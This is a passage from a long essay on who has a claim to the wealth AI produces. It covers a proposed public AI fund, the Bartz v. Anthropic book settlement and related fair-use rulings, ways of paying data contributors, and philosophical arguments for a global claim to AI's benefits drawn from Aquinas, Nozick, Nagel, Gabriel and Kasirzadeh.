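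DeHaven's main objection is that a government should regulate an industry neutrally, and it can't if it owns part of that industry, however carefully Congress designs the stake. Suppose a safety rule delayed new models and cut the value of AI companies by a tenth. The fund would lose $700 billion, and the payout would fall by about $100 per person. Constituents would complain to the legislators who voted for the rule. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against such regulation.

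The usual reply is that the government already profits from the companies it regulates, through the 21% corporation tax. But few voters know how much of that tax comes from Nvidia, whereas they would notice a dividend cheque even if it were smaller. The bill partly addresses this problem by requiring the commission to put public safety ahead of profit, but it places no such requirement on Congress, which would write the safety rules. Paying for services out of general revenue, as Norway does, would make the link less visible, but that visibility is what makes a dividend popular.

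### What a citizen could demand at each stage

Before any bill passes, an American has no claim on an AI company's shares. At most, the owners owe a contribution under general justice, and a law has to set the amount. Aquinas also says elsewhere in the *Summa* that a law is unjust if it imposes burdens unequally, even for the common good. A shareholder in Nvidia who loses half her stake can fairly ask why her neighbour with the same amount in an oil company loses nothing. Sanders would answer that AI is made from other people's work. But if that is the reason, the debt is one of commutative justice, and those people should be paid before the public.

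If Congress passed the bill and the courts upheld it, each company would owe the Treasury a number of shares that anyone could calculate. If a company refused to hand them over, an ordinary citizen could only complain that the government had failed to collect. She couldn't sue the company herself, because American courts don't generally let one taxpayer enforce another's taxes.

Once the shares were in the fund, they would be common property, and Congress would be the distributor. A citizen would then have a claim of distributive justice to fair treatment in whatever Congress handed out, but not yet a claim to $1,020. Under the bill, the 5% is only "authorized to be appropriated", which in American budget law means that Congress may spend the money but has to pass another law to do so. Congress could put everything into housing, or leave the money in the fund. The bill doesn't require the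 payments to be equal either. In *Wielechowski*, the Alaska Supreme Court held that the state's dividend formula could not move money without an appropriation, and that formula, unlike the bill, set an amount to be transferred for dividends.

She could demand a definite sum only if a further law fixed a payment, and only for as long as Congress kept renewing that law. A child who receives two SpaceX shares will have something much smaller, but once the shares are in her account she will own them and won't need a vote in Congress to keep them.

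## Authors' claims over the books used to train AI

Some of the people whose work Sanders calls stolen are now getting money from an AI company. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. In late November 2026, it began paying the owners of books it had downloaded from pirate websites. The novelist Courtney Milan, who was not one of the three, received a first instalment and put the usual amount at about $2,200 a book, according to Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026). To be paid, she didn't have to show that AI wealth belongs to everyone, or even that Anthropic is rich.

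### Bought books and pirated books

In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from three pirate collections: Books3, Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. From 2024 it bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. It cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. It kept all the files in a central library and copied selections from it to train its models.

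Anthropic copied the books without permission and argued that this was fair use, an exception in American copyright law for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. Judges weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair. In *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied them separately to each way Anthropic had used the books.

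| Factor | Training models | Scanning bought books | Keeping pirated books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | For Anthropic | For Anthropic | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | For Anthropic | For Anthropic | Against |
| Effect on the market | For Anthropic | Neutral | Against |

Alsup held that training was fair use because the models learned from the books how to write something different. The authors hadn't alleged that Claude gave its users infringing copies. Scanning was also fair use because each file replaced a paper copy Anthropic owned. But fair use did not cover the permanent library of pirated books, and buying a copy of a book later wouldn't cancel the liability for stealing it.

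Anthropic pirated two novels by Andrea Bartz, after whom the case is named, and also bought and scanned copies of those two and two more. The ruling left her with a claim over the pirated copies but not the scanned ones. If Anthropic bought her books second-hand, she earned nothing from those sales.

### How the $1.5 billion is divided

Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated library. A court can award between $200 and $150,000 for each work, depending mainly on how deliberate the copying was. The total could have ranged from $96 million to $72 billion for the 482,460 works that the settlement eventually covered. The authors also risked getting nothing if they lost at trial or on appeal, so both sides had reason to settle.

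Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement terms on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and had to be on an agreed list of works that Anthropic took from Library Genesis or the Pirate Library Mirror. The owner had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

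By April, owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works. The judge awarded the lawyers $101.6 million of the $187.5 million they had asked for. After the fee and other costs, about $1.38 billion is left, enough to pay about $3,100 for each work claimed by April. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first instalment is about 70% of each award, and the rest will follow once Anthropic has finished paying into the fund. Several people appealed against the approval, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), but the payments have gone ahead.

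Authors often have to share the award. For general and university press books, the default is half for the author and half for the publisher, according to the Authors Guild, which represents American writers. An author who holds all the rights, as most self-published authors do, gets the whole award. Textbooks have no default, and a textbook authors' association complains that some publishers are claiming 85% to 95% (Gary, 2026, *Accord Anthropic*). The association also points out that a publisher can spread its legal costs over thousands of titles, while one author might spend more on a lawyer than the award is worth.

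Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the game Dungeons & Dragons, owns the copyright in its novels and could have kept its share of an AI copyright settlement. It is giving that share to the writers instead, according to Wargamer's *Wizards of the Coast shares AI copyright settlement money with D&D's authors* (2026). Aquinas would call this liberality, because the writers had no claim to the money until the company promised it to them.

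### A debt that doesn't depend on profit

Anthropic's $1.5 billion book settlement is a clear case of commutative justice. The company took copies that belonged to particular owners and must compensate them whether or not it gained anything. Anthropic paid the first $300 million in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*, and was still making an operating loss a year later.

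The debt may not depend on training. Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) describes the money as payment for using pirated books to train the chatbot. But Anthropic told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that it used no part of the two pirate collections to train any commercially released model. Judge Alsup had found that Anthropic trained some models on parts of those collections. Both statements can be true if Anthropic never released those models commercially. In that case, the pirated copies added little to the products Anthropic sells, but the copyright holders still have a claim because Anthropic took the books.

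Anthropic's payment of $3,000 per book is harder to explain as restitution, because one copy might cost $20. Aquinas held that a thief must return what he took, and owes more only once a judge imposes it as a penalty. By that standard, most of the $3,000 is a penalty, or money Anthropic paid to avoid a much larger one.

### People the settlement leaves out

An American author has copyright in a book as soon as she writes it, but if she didn't register it in time, she generally can't claim statutory damages of $200 to $150,000. She has to prove what she lost, which may be the price of one copy. Anthropic wronged her in the same way it wronged a registered author. Several owners of unlisted works, including a group of Italian publishers, asked Judge Martínez-Olguín to widen the settlement's list. She refused, partly because people outside the settlement can still sue. But a lawsuit over a single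 unregistered book would almost certainly cost more than the author could win.

The settlement also omits Books3. Kirk Wallace Johnson, one of the three authors who brought the case, wrote a book that Alsup lists as pirated only from that collection.

People who labelled data for wages have a different complaint. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that a contractor had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label violent and abusive text for OpenAI. A worker who received the wage she agreed to has no obvious claim to royalties. But Leo XIII taught in *Rerum Novarum* that a wage must be enough to support a thrifty worker, even if he has agreed to less. If he was right, her employer may still owe her the difference, whether or not the model succeeded.

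### Rulings since *Bartz*

*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) concludes that American courts haven't settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work. The first appeals court to rule on the question decided against the AI company, ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had used short summaries of points of law, written by editors at Thomson Reuters's legal research service Westlaw, to prepare about 25,000 memos, and had trained a rival search tool on the memos. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* reports that the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held on 29 September 2026 that this was not fair use.

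The judges stressed that the tool found existing passages and wrote nothing new, so the ruling doesn't decide whether Anthropic or OpenAI may train on novels. But they disagreed with Alsup on two points that also matter for novels. Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without books, but still found its use of them reasonable. The appeals court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying", as quoted in the National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*. The court also counted the loss of fees that Thomson Reuters could have charged for training data, a kind of loss that Alsup had refused to count.

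ROSS no longer operates, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). A court must still decide the damages. ROSS can owe Thomson Reuters money without getting rich from AI, though Thomson Reuters may find it hard to collect.

Anthropic still faces lawsuits from Canadian writers, news publishers, the largest music publishers and authors who opted out of the settlement. The music publishers complain about what its models produce as well as what it copied, while the *Bartz* authors complained only about the copying.

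### Whether learning takes anything from an author

Alsup's main reason for allowing training is also the best objection to paying authors for it. People have always drawn on the books they read in their own writing. A reader may have to pay for a copy, but nobody expects her to pay again whenever she uses what she learned. Alsup compared the authors' fear of competition from AI to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. After the training, the author still has her book and can sell it to anyone, so by Aquinas's arithmetic she has lost nothing.

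One reply is that a model can write far more than any class of schoolchildren. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another 2025 case, Judge Vince Chhabria also found that the training was fair use, but warned that a flood of AI writing could dilute the market for an author's work and that better evidence of this might defeat the defence. The harm could be serious, but it doesn't depend on whose books a company used. A romance novelist whose books never entered a training set would lose as many readers to machine-written romances as one whose books did. So dilution may be a good reason for a legislature to support all writers, but it is a poor way to identify whom a company has wronged.

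Another reply is that the author loses a licence fee. This argument is circular unless she already has a right to charge for training. Without that right, she has lost only a fee she would have liked to receive. Alsup assumed that a market in such licences could develop but held that copyright law gave authors no right to it. The Third Circuit treated such a market as something Thomson Reuters could lose.

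The objection therefore seems right about books that a company bought, under the law as Alsup read it. But it doesn't show that the law should stay that way. A legislature could give authors the right to license training, as it gave them copyright, and companies that trained on their books without a license would then owe them a fee.

### Data as labour

Most of the text that trains a model comes from people who never wrote a book. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl argue that companies should treat this data as work and pay for it, instead of collecting it for free as a by-product. They want organisations like trade unions to negotiate for many people at once, because one person has almost no bargaining power against a large company.

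A union agreement on pay for future data would give members ordinary claims. If the union agreed a rate of $5 for each hour of recorded conversation, a member who supplied ten hours could demand $50. But the union would need to represent most of the people who could supply similar data, or buyers could go elsewhere. According to the record before the US District Court for the Northern District of California, an Anthropic manager asked major publishers about licences in 2024, let the talks lapse and bought printed copies from distributors and retailers instead.

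Past data is harder to describe as labour. Someone who explained on a forum in 2009 how to fix a boiler was helping another user, not working for an AI company, and no one had agreed to pay him. Nozick argued that people can't create a debt by giving others benefits they never asked for. That argument is weaker here because AI companies went looking for the text. Alsup found that Anthropic valued well-written books, and that without them it would have had to spend more on staff writers, engineers and computing. But restitution requires a loss or something taken, and a saving for Anthropic isn't automatically a loss for the person who wrote the text.

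A levy could pay authors without requiring an agreement with each one. Germany has charged a levy on recording equipment since 1965 because people use it to copy music at home. Collecting societies pass the money to artists and authors. An AI levy could work similarly, but somebody would have to decide how much each author gets.

### Measuring one person's contribution

Suppose a model trained on three books earns $90,000. Books A and B contain the same facts, so training on either one adds $60,000 and training on both adds no more. Book C covers a different subject and always adds $30,000.

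The obvious test, measuring what the company would lose without each book, assigns no value to A or B and leaves $60,000 unattributed. The company would lose nothing without A because it would still have B, and vice versa. Without C, it would lose $30,000.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, handles overlap better. It adds the books one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each book adds. Book A adds $60,000 if it comes before B and nothing if it comes after, so its average is $30,000. B and C also average $30,000 each, so the three shares add up to the full $90,000.

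To measure each book's influence on a model exactly, a company would have to train a model on every possible combination of books. Three books have eight combinations, counting the empty one. For the 482,460 works in the settlement, the number of combinations is about 145,000 digits long. Researchers therefore estimate influence from a trained model by calculating how its answers would change if a passage counted for slightly more in training. When Anthropic researchers tried this in 2023, they found that influence was usually spread over many passages. Companies can more easily measure the influence of large groups of books, and Anthropic tested how its models changed when it used more, fewer or different books.

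Even a perfect measure of a text's influence on a model would require a choice about which outputs to count. A history of Kenya may strongly influence answers about Kenya but have almost no influence on computer code, which may earn the company more. Some texts have a negative influence because they make the model worse, but nobody thinks their authors should pay the company. So influence can help set a rate of pay, but it can't show that a company owes authors payment.

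### One sum divided three ways

Suppose 100 people supplied everything used to train a small model, and there is $1.2 million to divide among them. A thriller writer supplied ten books that resemble many others, and a historian supplied two unusual ones. A programmer wrote thousands of forum answers, and a labeller spent a year correcting the model's mistakes. The other 96 each wrote a few posts. Assume somebody has measured their influence as 5% for the thriller writer, 20% for the historian, 30% for the programmer, 25% for the labeller and 20% for the other 96 together.

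| Contributor | Divided by book | Divided by influence | Divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller writer | $1,000,000 | $60,000 | $12,000 |
| Historian | $200,000 | $240,000 | $12,000 |
| Programmer | $0 | $360,000 | $12,000 |
| Labeller | $0 | $300,000 | $12,000 |
| Each of the other 96 | $0 | $2,500 | $12,000 |

The thriller writer does best when each book counts the same, which is how the *Bartz* settlement works. The historian, the programmer and the labeller do best under division by influence. If the 100 people voted, equal shares would beat division by book by 98 to 2 and division by influence by 96 to 4, but winning the vote wouldn't make equal shares fair.

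Dividing the money by book is roughly right as restitution for stolen books, even if a book taught the model nothing. Dividing it by each contribution's influence on the model is a better way to pay for useful work, though data labellers have already received a wage for theirs. Equal shares make sense only if the training material was common property, and a thriller writer would deny that her novels ever were.

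Equal shares also become very small when everyone counts as a contributor. If Anthropic's $1.5 billion went to the roughly six billion people who use the internet, each would get 25 cents. Paying them $250 each would take $1.5 trillion, about what the company was worth at its IPO price.

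## The argument that everyone alive has a claim

About two billion people don't use the internet, and the Kenyan farmer may be one of them. If so, she wrote none of the text that AI companies used to train their models, and even the 25 cents would go to other people. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that she has a claim anyway. Their central thesis about advanced technologies such as AI is that "everyone has a claim to benefit materially from their invention and use". Both work at Google DeepMind, though they note in the paper that the views are their own.

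Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. The instrument could save mothers and babies in difficult births, but the family kept it secret for more than three generations. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar design, and within a decade forceps were part of ordinary medicine. Most people would say the Chamberlens behaved badly, but it is harder to say whether they wronged a stranger in Antwerp who died in childbirth. Nozick would say they did not, because she was no worse off than if they had invented nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend the opposite answer for technologies as far-reaching as AI.

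### What the claim covers

Everyone has a claim, including people who did nothing to help create the technology. The claim applies to technologies that change many parts of life and can do enormous good, as electricity did. If AI falls short of that, the claim might not apply to it.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mean a benefit that people actually receive, whether in goods, services or money, and not just an opportunity to get one. Suppose a company sells its chatbot in Kenya for $20 a month, as it does everywhere else. The farmer is free to subscribe, but if she lives on $3 a day and has no electricity, she can't afford the chatbot or use it. A say in how the world governs AI is a separate matter, since she could receive a yearly payment without having a representative on a global safety council, or the reverse. They think people probably have a right to a say as well, but they argue here only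 for the benefit.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* states an older, less demanding principle in its title. A company that benefited seven billion people but not the farmer would do very well by that standard, but if Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are right, it would still owe her something.

They offer five arguments, which differ in who would have to pay and for how long.

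| Argument | Main premise | Who would owe | When the claim ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Everyone has a right to basic goods, and some people need technology to get them | States first, then others who are able to help | When everyone has those goods |
| Beneficence | People ought to do great good when it costs them little | Whoever controls the technology | Only when sharing can do no more good at a small cost |
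| Circumstances of birth | It is unfair that birthplace largely decides how well people live | Fortunate states, and perhaps companies and individuals | When birthplace no longer decides it |
| Shared knowledge | Inventors draw on inherited knowledge and on work done all over the world | Those who build technology and profit from it | When they have made a fair return, whether or not anyone is in need |
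| Global economic institutions | The rules of the world economy are unjust | Everyone who takes part, above all the powerful | When the rules are just |

### Human rights and Article 27

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948. Article 27 gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits", and protects the moral and material interests of authors and scientists in their own work. Latin American delegates championed the right to share in science because they thought countries needed it for economic development. The Soviet delegates wanted to add that science should serve the cause of peace. René Cassin, a French jurist who helped write the declaration, saw science as part of humanity's common heritage.

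This comes close to stating the farmer's claim, but the declaration isn't a treaty. A 1966 covenant repeats the right and binds the states that ratify it. Kenya has ratified it and the United States hasn't, so the farmer has a treaty right against her own government, which has no company like Nvidia to tax.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on a narrower and less disputed set of rights, to things like food, health care, shelter and basic education. Sometimes people can secure these only with a particular technology, such as a drug during an epidemic or a phone network after an earthquake. They argue that the need then overrides the owner's right to exclusive control. This resembles Aquinas's rule about the starving man, but it covers more people. Aquinas required an immediate danger. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the severity of a need matters more than its suddenness, so years of poor nutrition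 would count.

One objection is that very few people need AI in this way. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that AI isn't yet necessary for most rights, but they think a technology can also qualify by being the best available means of fulfilling a right. Mobile phones helped people in poor countries to earn a living, learn and get health care, without many of the obstacles that hold back foreign aid. What counts as a decent minimum also rises over time. If AI makes good medical advice very cheap, a right to basic health care may come to include it.

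They also concede the objection that the claim runs out. Once the farmer has enough food, a clinic and a school for her children, this argument entitles her to nothing more, however rich the AI companies become.

### How a duty passes to whoever can help

The farmer has unmet needs, but she still has to find someone who owes her help. Many philosophers hold that human rights bind states first, and that other parties inherit the duty if a state can't or won't fulfil it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh borrow the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's image of "waves of duty", which spread outward until they reach those best able to act. Suppose nobody in the farmer's district can diagnose tuberculosis. The patients' first claim is against the Kenyan health ministry. If the ministry has no money, the duty passes to richer governments, and if they do nothing, it may reach a company whose model can read chest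 X-rays.

Others hold that human rights bind everyone from the start, companies included. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that on this view the duties to provide help are imperfect, which leaves each party some choice in how to fulfil them. They say this choice is limited because each party should do a fair share, and when some refuse, the rest may have to do more.

Suppose sixty districts need the X-ray model and four companies can supply it, so each company's fair share is fifteen districts. If one company refuses, its fifteen districts go without. On one view, the other three have done enough by supplying their own shares. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh side with philosophers who think the three may also have to supply the remaining districts, which would be five more each.

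A patient in one of those fifteen districts has a right to help, but until somebody assigns the districts, each of the three companies can say that another company was responsible for hers. If all three do nothing, they all seem to have wronged her, as a crowd on the riverbank would wrong Ann by letting her drown. If each takes some districts and hers is left over, it is much less clear which company she can blame. An agreement between the companies, or an international body with the authority to divide up the work, could settle which company is responsible for each district.

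The ability to help also supports only some claims on AI companies when it is the sole basis for them. An AI company may be the only party with a model that reads X-rays, so the duty to supply it can't pass to anyone else. But if the district needs $2 million for a clinic, Saudi Aramco can pay as easily as Nvidia. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that technology often works where transfers of money fail. That is a reason to send the model, but it doesn't give the district a special claim on AI companies' profits.

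### A duty of beneficence with no claimant

In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt. Volvo gave up some income by letting other manufacturers use the patent without paying royalties, and the design has saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the builders of AI will often be able to do an enormous amount of good while giving up some income, as Volvo did.

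Act consequentialists, who hold that everyone must always bring about the best outcome they can, would say such builders have to share. Many people reject that theory because it requires too much of people and allows some to suffer for the benefit of others. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore rely on a weaker principle, that if someone can achieve something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, it would be wrong not to. This principle applies even if no one is poor, and it covers any kind of benefit.

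The obvious objection is that advanced AI costs a great deal to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that this cost should be weighed against the good that results. If a company spent $10 billion on sharing a technology and people gained $500 billion from it, the cost would be small relative to the gain. But on this measure almost any sacrifice is small if it helps enough people, so the weaker principle begins to require nearly as much as the theory it replaced. The philosopher Richard Miller holds that the absolute size of the giver's sacrifice also matters, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that his view needs further scrutiny.

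A further difficulty is that the principle, even if sound, may not give everyone a claim, which is what Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are trying to show. Suppose a company can afford to provide free AI tutors in Kenya or Peru but not both, and chooses Peru because the tutors would do more good there. It has done what beneficence requires. The Kenyan pupils get nothing, but they can't say that the company wronged them. If the company had kept the money, it would have acted wrongly, but neither group could say that the money was due to them. Doing the most good may even require leaving some people out.

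Defenders of this argument could answer that a company wrongs everyone it could easily have helped. That is plausible when the company could help everyone at once, for instance by publishing a design that anybody can copy. The Chamberlens could have told every surgeon in Europe about the forceps in one pamphlet. The answer is much less plausible when helping each additional person uses more resources, as it does with cash or computing power.

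### The luck of where people are born

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a rich country. Nobody chooses where they are born. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, quoted in the Mises Review, calls being born in a poor country "as arbitrary a determinant of one's fate" as being born into a poor family. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add the premise that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. They conclude that fortunate people, or their governments, have a responsibility to make things fairer, and that access to technology is one of the best ways to do so.

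Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue for sharing technology rather than money because earlier technologies did a lot to determine which countries grew rich, and because rich countries aren't transferring enough money anyway. Both points are reasonable, but they again support access to AI over a share of its profits.

Other philosophers accept that the inequality is unfair but deny that anyone has a duty to correct it if nobody caused it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh first reply that defenders may "dig in and hold the line", since people take fairness seriously in ordinary life. That won't persuade anyone who doubts the premise, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't rely on it much. They add that fairness may be only one of several sources of such duties.

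The argument can't give everyone a claim, a problem they don't discuss. It gives the farmer a complaint because she was unlucky. A healthy heir in Monaco was very lucky, so on this argument he is one of the people who should pay. He has no unmet human rights either. If everyone has a claim, his would have to rest on something he shares with everybody else.

### Knowledge inherited from the dead

He shares in what Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call a "global tree of knowledge", the ideas, data and methods that people have built up over thousands of years. Einstein built on Newton. Computers run on a logic that Leibniz and Boole developed long before the first one was built. Companies need this knowledge to build AI models, and no company or country could have produced all of it alone.

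One argument rests on how science works. Scientists take part in a practice that has lasted for many generations and exists for the common benefit, or "for the relief of man's estate", as Francis Bacon put it in 1605. The sociologist Robert Merton called one of its norms communalism: people who take from the common stock of knowledge should also add to it. On this argument, AI companies owe a return because they take a great deal from that stock.

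Scientists ordinarily make that return by publishing what they find. AI companies differ in how far they do this. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and OpenAI built its products on it. Whether a company has kept the norm seems to depend on whether it publishes its discoveries or keeps them secret, not on how rich it becomes.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give two reasons why publication may not be enough. Some discoveries are too dangerous to publish, and a company can instead give back by offering safe products based on them. Science needs healthy, educated people, so a company contributes more if it also puts some of its profits into schools and health care. They mention research on "lost Einsteins", people who would have made important inventions if they had grown up with the means to. This is a good reason to pay for schools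 in Kenya, but it concerns future discoveries. It therefore favours a gifted child over her grandmother, although both are supposed to have a claim.

It is also unclear who the creditor is. Boole died in 1864, so nobody can pay him. Perhaps everyone alive is his heir, but then each heir has inherited the whole of his logic, and nobody has less of it because Nvidia uses it. By contrast, if a landowner keeps a farmer off a field, the farmer loses the crops she could have grown there, and rent could compensate her. An inheritance of ideas seems to give everyone a right to use them and a complaint against anybody who tries to stop others from using them, but it less easily gives everyone a right to rent.

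### Nozick on benefits nobody asked for

Nozick objected more generally to debts of this kind. He attacked the principle of fairness, which he took from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and from Rawls. Under this principle, when people limit their own freedom in a fair scheme that benefits everyone, those who accept the benefits must do their part too.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks the reader to imagine that some neighbours set up a public address system to entertain the neighbourhood and assign every adult one day a year to run it. You have sometimes listened and enjoyed it, and now your turn has come. Nozick thinks you have no duty to give up the day, because you might reasonably prefer to have neither the broadcasts nor the work. He also says that someone who throws books into people's houses can't then demand payment for them. He concludes that although people benefit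 from language and customs that "long-forgotten people" created, they don't owe a "general floating debt" that the present society can collect.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies actively collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and turn it into products for sale, unlike people who benefit passively when their houses fill up with books. This is true, but it doesn't quite answer Nozick, because opening a window to listen is also an action. He also asks, with obvious disbelief, whether you would have to leave the radio off to avoid free riding.

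Nozick's own discussion contains a better answer. He says that, at the very least, a person should owe nothing unless the benefits are worth more to him than his share of the costs. The listener may fail that test, but an AI company would pass it easily. It would give up a tenth of its profits rather than do without humanity's knowledge, since without mathematics it would have no profits. Nozick objected to the principle even with this condition, partly because someone who barely gains might have to contribute as much as someone who gains a lot. Companies that have gained more than almost anyone can't make that complaint.

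Nozick makes a harder point for Gabriel and Kasirzadeh near the end of the same passage, where he writes that you certainly don't have to repay someone for benefits "which yet others provided". If the farmer or the heir in Monaco billed Nvidia for Boole's logic, they would be asking to be repaid for something Boole provided. Nozick seems right. A company may owe something for the knowledge it inherited, but it doesn't follow that it owes the people now alive.

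Nozick denies both that the principle of fairness creates obligations and that it would allow others to enforce them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that he was concerned only with enforcement, which would leave room for a duty to repay that nobody may enforce. Later in life he did describe ethics as having several layers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he held that a society may compel people only to respect one another's negative rights, meaning rights against interference. On that view, people could still criticise an ungrateful AI company, but a government couldn't tax it for ingratitude.

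The argument also applies to much more than AI. A baker uses yeast, arithmetic and a language that she didn't invent, so she should owe a little too. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh limit their claim to technologies that transform society, presumably because the gains are so much larger. Larger gains justify a larger charge, but companies outside AI would still owe something, so a general tax on high profits would fit the argument better.

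### What people contribute now

The living have a better claim to payment for what they do themselves. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that an AI company needs educated workers, laboratories, online data, power grids, transport and a world trading system. Miners, teachers, railway workers and taxpayers in many countries sustain all of these. Their principle is that everyone who contributes to a joint effort should get something back, and that people who contribute a lot should get more than a little. Living people provide these benefits, so Nozick's point about benefits from other people no longer applies.

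His supporters could say that the company has already paid. The miner gets a wage, the teacher a salary and the state its taxes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that many of these people receive too little. That is probably true, but an underpaid miner is owed the rest of his wage, mainly by the mine's owner. If he is owed $1,000, a payment of $45 to each person on Earth would leave him $955 short and give the owner $45 as well.

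Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also ask whether everyone really contributes, and mention farmers, fishers, young children and people on remote islands. They have two replies.

One argument is that AI also uses natural resources, which may belong to everyone in common, as Thomas Paine argued in 1797 and as Leo XIV's teaching on the universal destination of goods implies. This would give the farmer, the children and the heir a claim, but only to a return on the copper and the land, which make up a small part of what Nvidia or Anthropic is worth.

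The other is that nobody can trace every contribution, so the best practical course is to pay everyone. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people in a village helped to build a dam, and no record survives of who they were. The dam earns $9,000. If the village pays everyone $9, each builder gets $1 less than the $10 an accurate list would have given him, and the other 100 people get $9 that they did nothing to earn. This may be the fairest thing to do, since any attempt to pick out the builders would leave some of them with nothing. But the 100 gain because the records are missing, and they would have had no complaint if the records had survived.

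Universal payment is a more doubtful solution for AI because some records of who contributed exist. Companies know which publishers they took books from and which contractors labelled their data. The farmer's contribution might be that she grew the coffee an engineer once drank. If that makes her a creditor, then nearly everyone is a creditor of nearly everyone else, and she owes the engineer something too.

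### Whether justice stops at the border

The fifth argument extends to the whole world Rawls's view that a society's main institutions must meet principles of justice. It doesn't depend on who helped to build AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that trade, treaties and sanctions now also organise cooperation, coerce people and shape their lives without their consent, so the world economy must meet similar principles. They judge that it fails even undemanding ones, since about 650 million people go hungry. The causes they name include trade rules that shelter industries in rich countries, and rules that let whoever holds power in a country sell off its natural resources. Everyone who takes part in the world economy shares a duty to repair this injustice, and AI companies gain a lot from the present system and have the means to help.

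Nagel would reject the argument at its first step. In *El problema de la justicia global* (2015), the Spanish translation of a 2005 article, he separates humanitarian duties from justice. Humanitarian duties depend on how badly off somebody is, and rich people owe help to anyone in the world who faces starvation or an early death from a preventable disease. Socio-economic justice is about how people fare compared with one another, even when nobody is starving, and Nagel holds that it applies only among members of the same state. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote the same article to support their argument from human rights.

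His reason is that the state forces citizens to obey its laws and also makes those laws in their name. Citizens therefore share responsibility for the results, and can ask why they should accept an inequality that comes from luck. Foreigners aren't in this position. When a country refuses to admit an immigrant, it may change her whole life, but it doesn't act in her name or ask her to accept the policy. It only has to respect her human rights. Nagel grants that citizenship is itself a matter of luck, but he denies that people have a duty to create a world government that would extend justice to everyone.

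If Nagel is right, a poor American can ask why American law lets a few shareholders keep most of the gains from AI, but the farmer can't. Once people in the poorest countries had a decent minimum, they would have no humanitarian claim to redistribution either. Nagel observes that this view is convenient for people in rich countries, though that doesn't make it false. He finds the choice difficult and says only that his view is probably correct.

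Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of notes from a philosophy class, raises two good objections to Nagel's argument. If border officials stop a trader from selling her goods, she seems able to ask why she should accept the rule they are enforcing. People under a dictator have little part in making the laws, so the argument may give them a weaker claim to equality than it gives citizens of a democracy, which would be perverse.

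World Trade Organization rules require Kenya to protect foreign patents, so a Kenyan court could shut down the Nairobi factory unless the government had licensed it to copy the patented drug. Nagel treats agreements of this sort as bargains between independent states, so on his view the patients should take their complaint to the government that signed. This is not a fair answer, because Kenya could not easily have refused when staying out would have meant worse access to most of the world's markets.

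Cohen and Sabel's *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* ("No justice outside the state?", 2006) replies to Nagel. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh count them among the philosophers who think justice applies globally but requires less than it does at home. By contrast, Michael Walzer's *Global and Local Justice* proposes starting with only concern for other people's suffering and a few widely shared moral principles. Something like Cohen and Sabel's position seems the most plausible. People who write rules that bind foreigners should be able to justify those rules to them. On this view, the farmer can object to unfair patent and trade rules and has a claim to have them changed, but she has no claim to a share of Nvidia's earnings.

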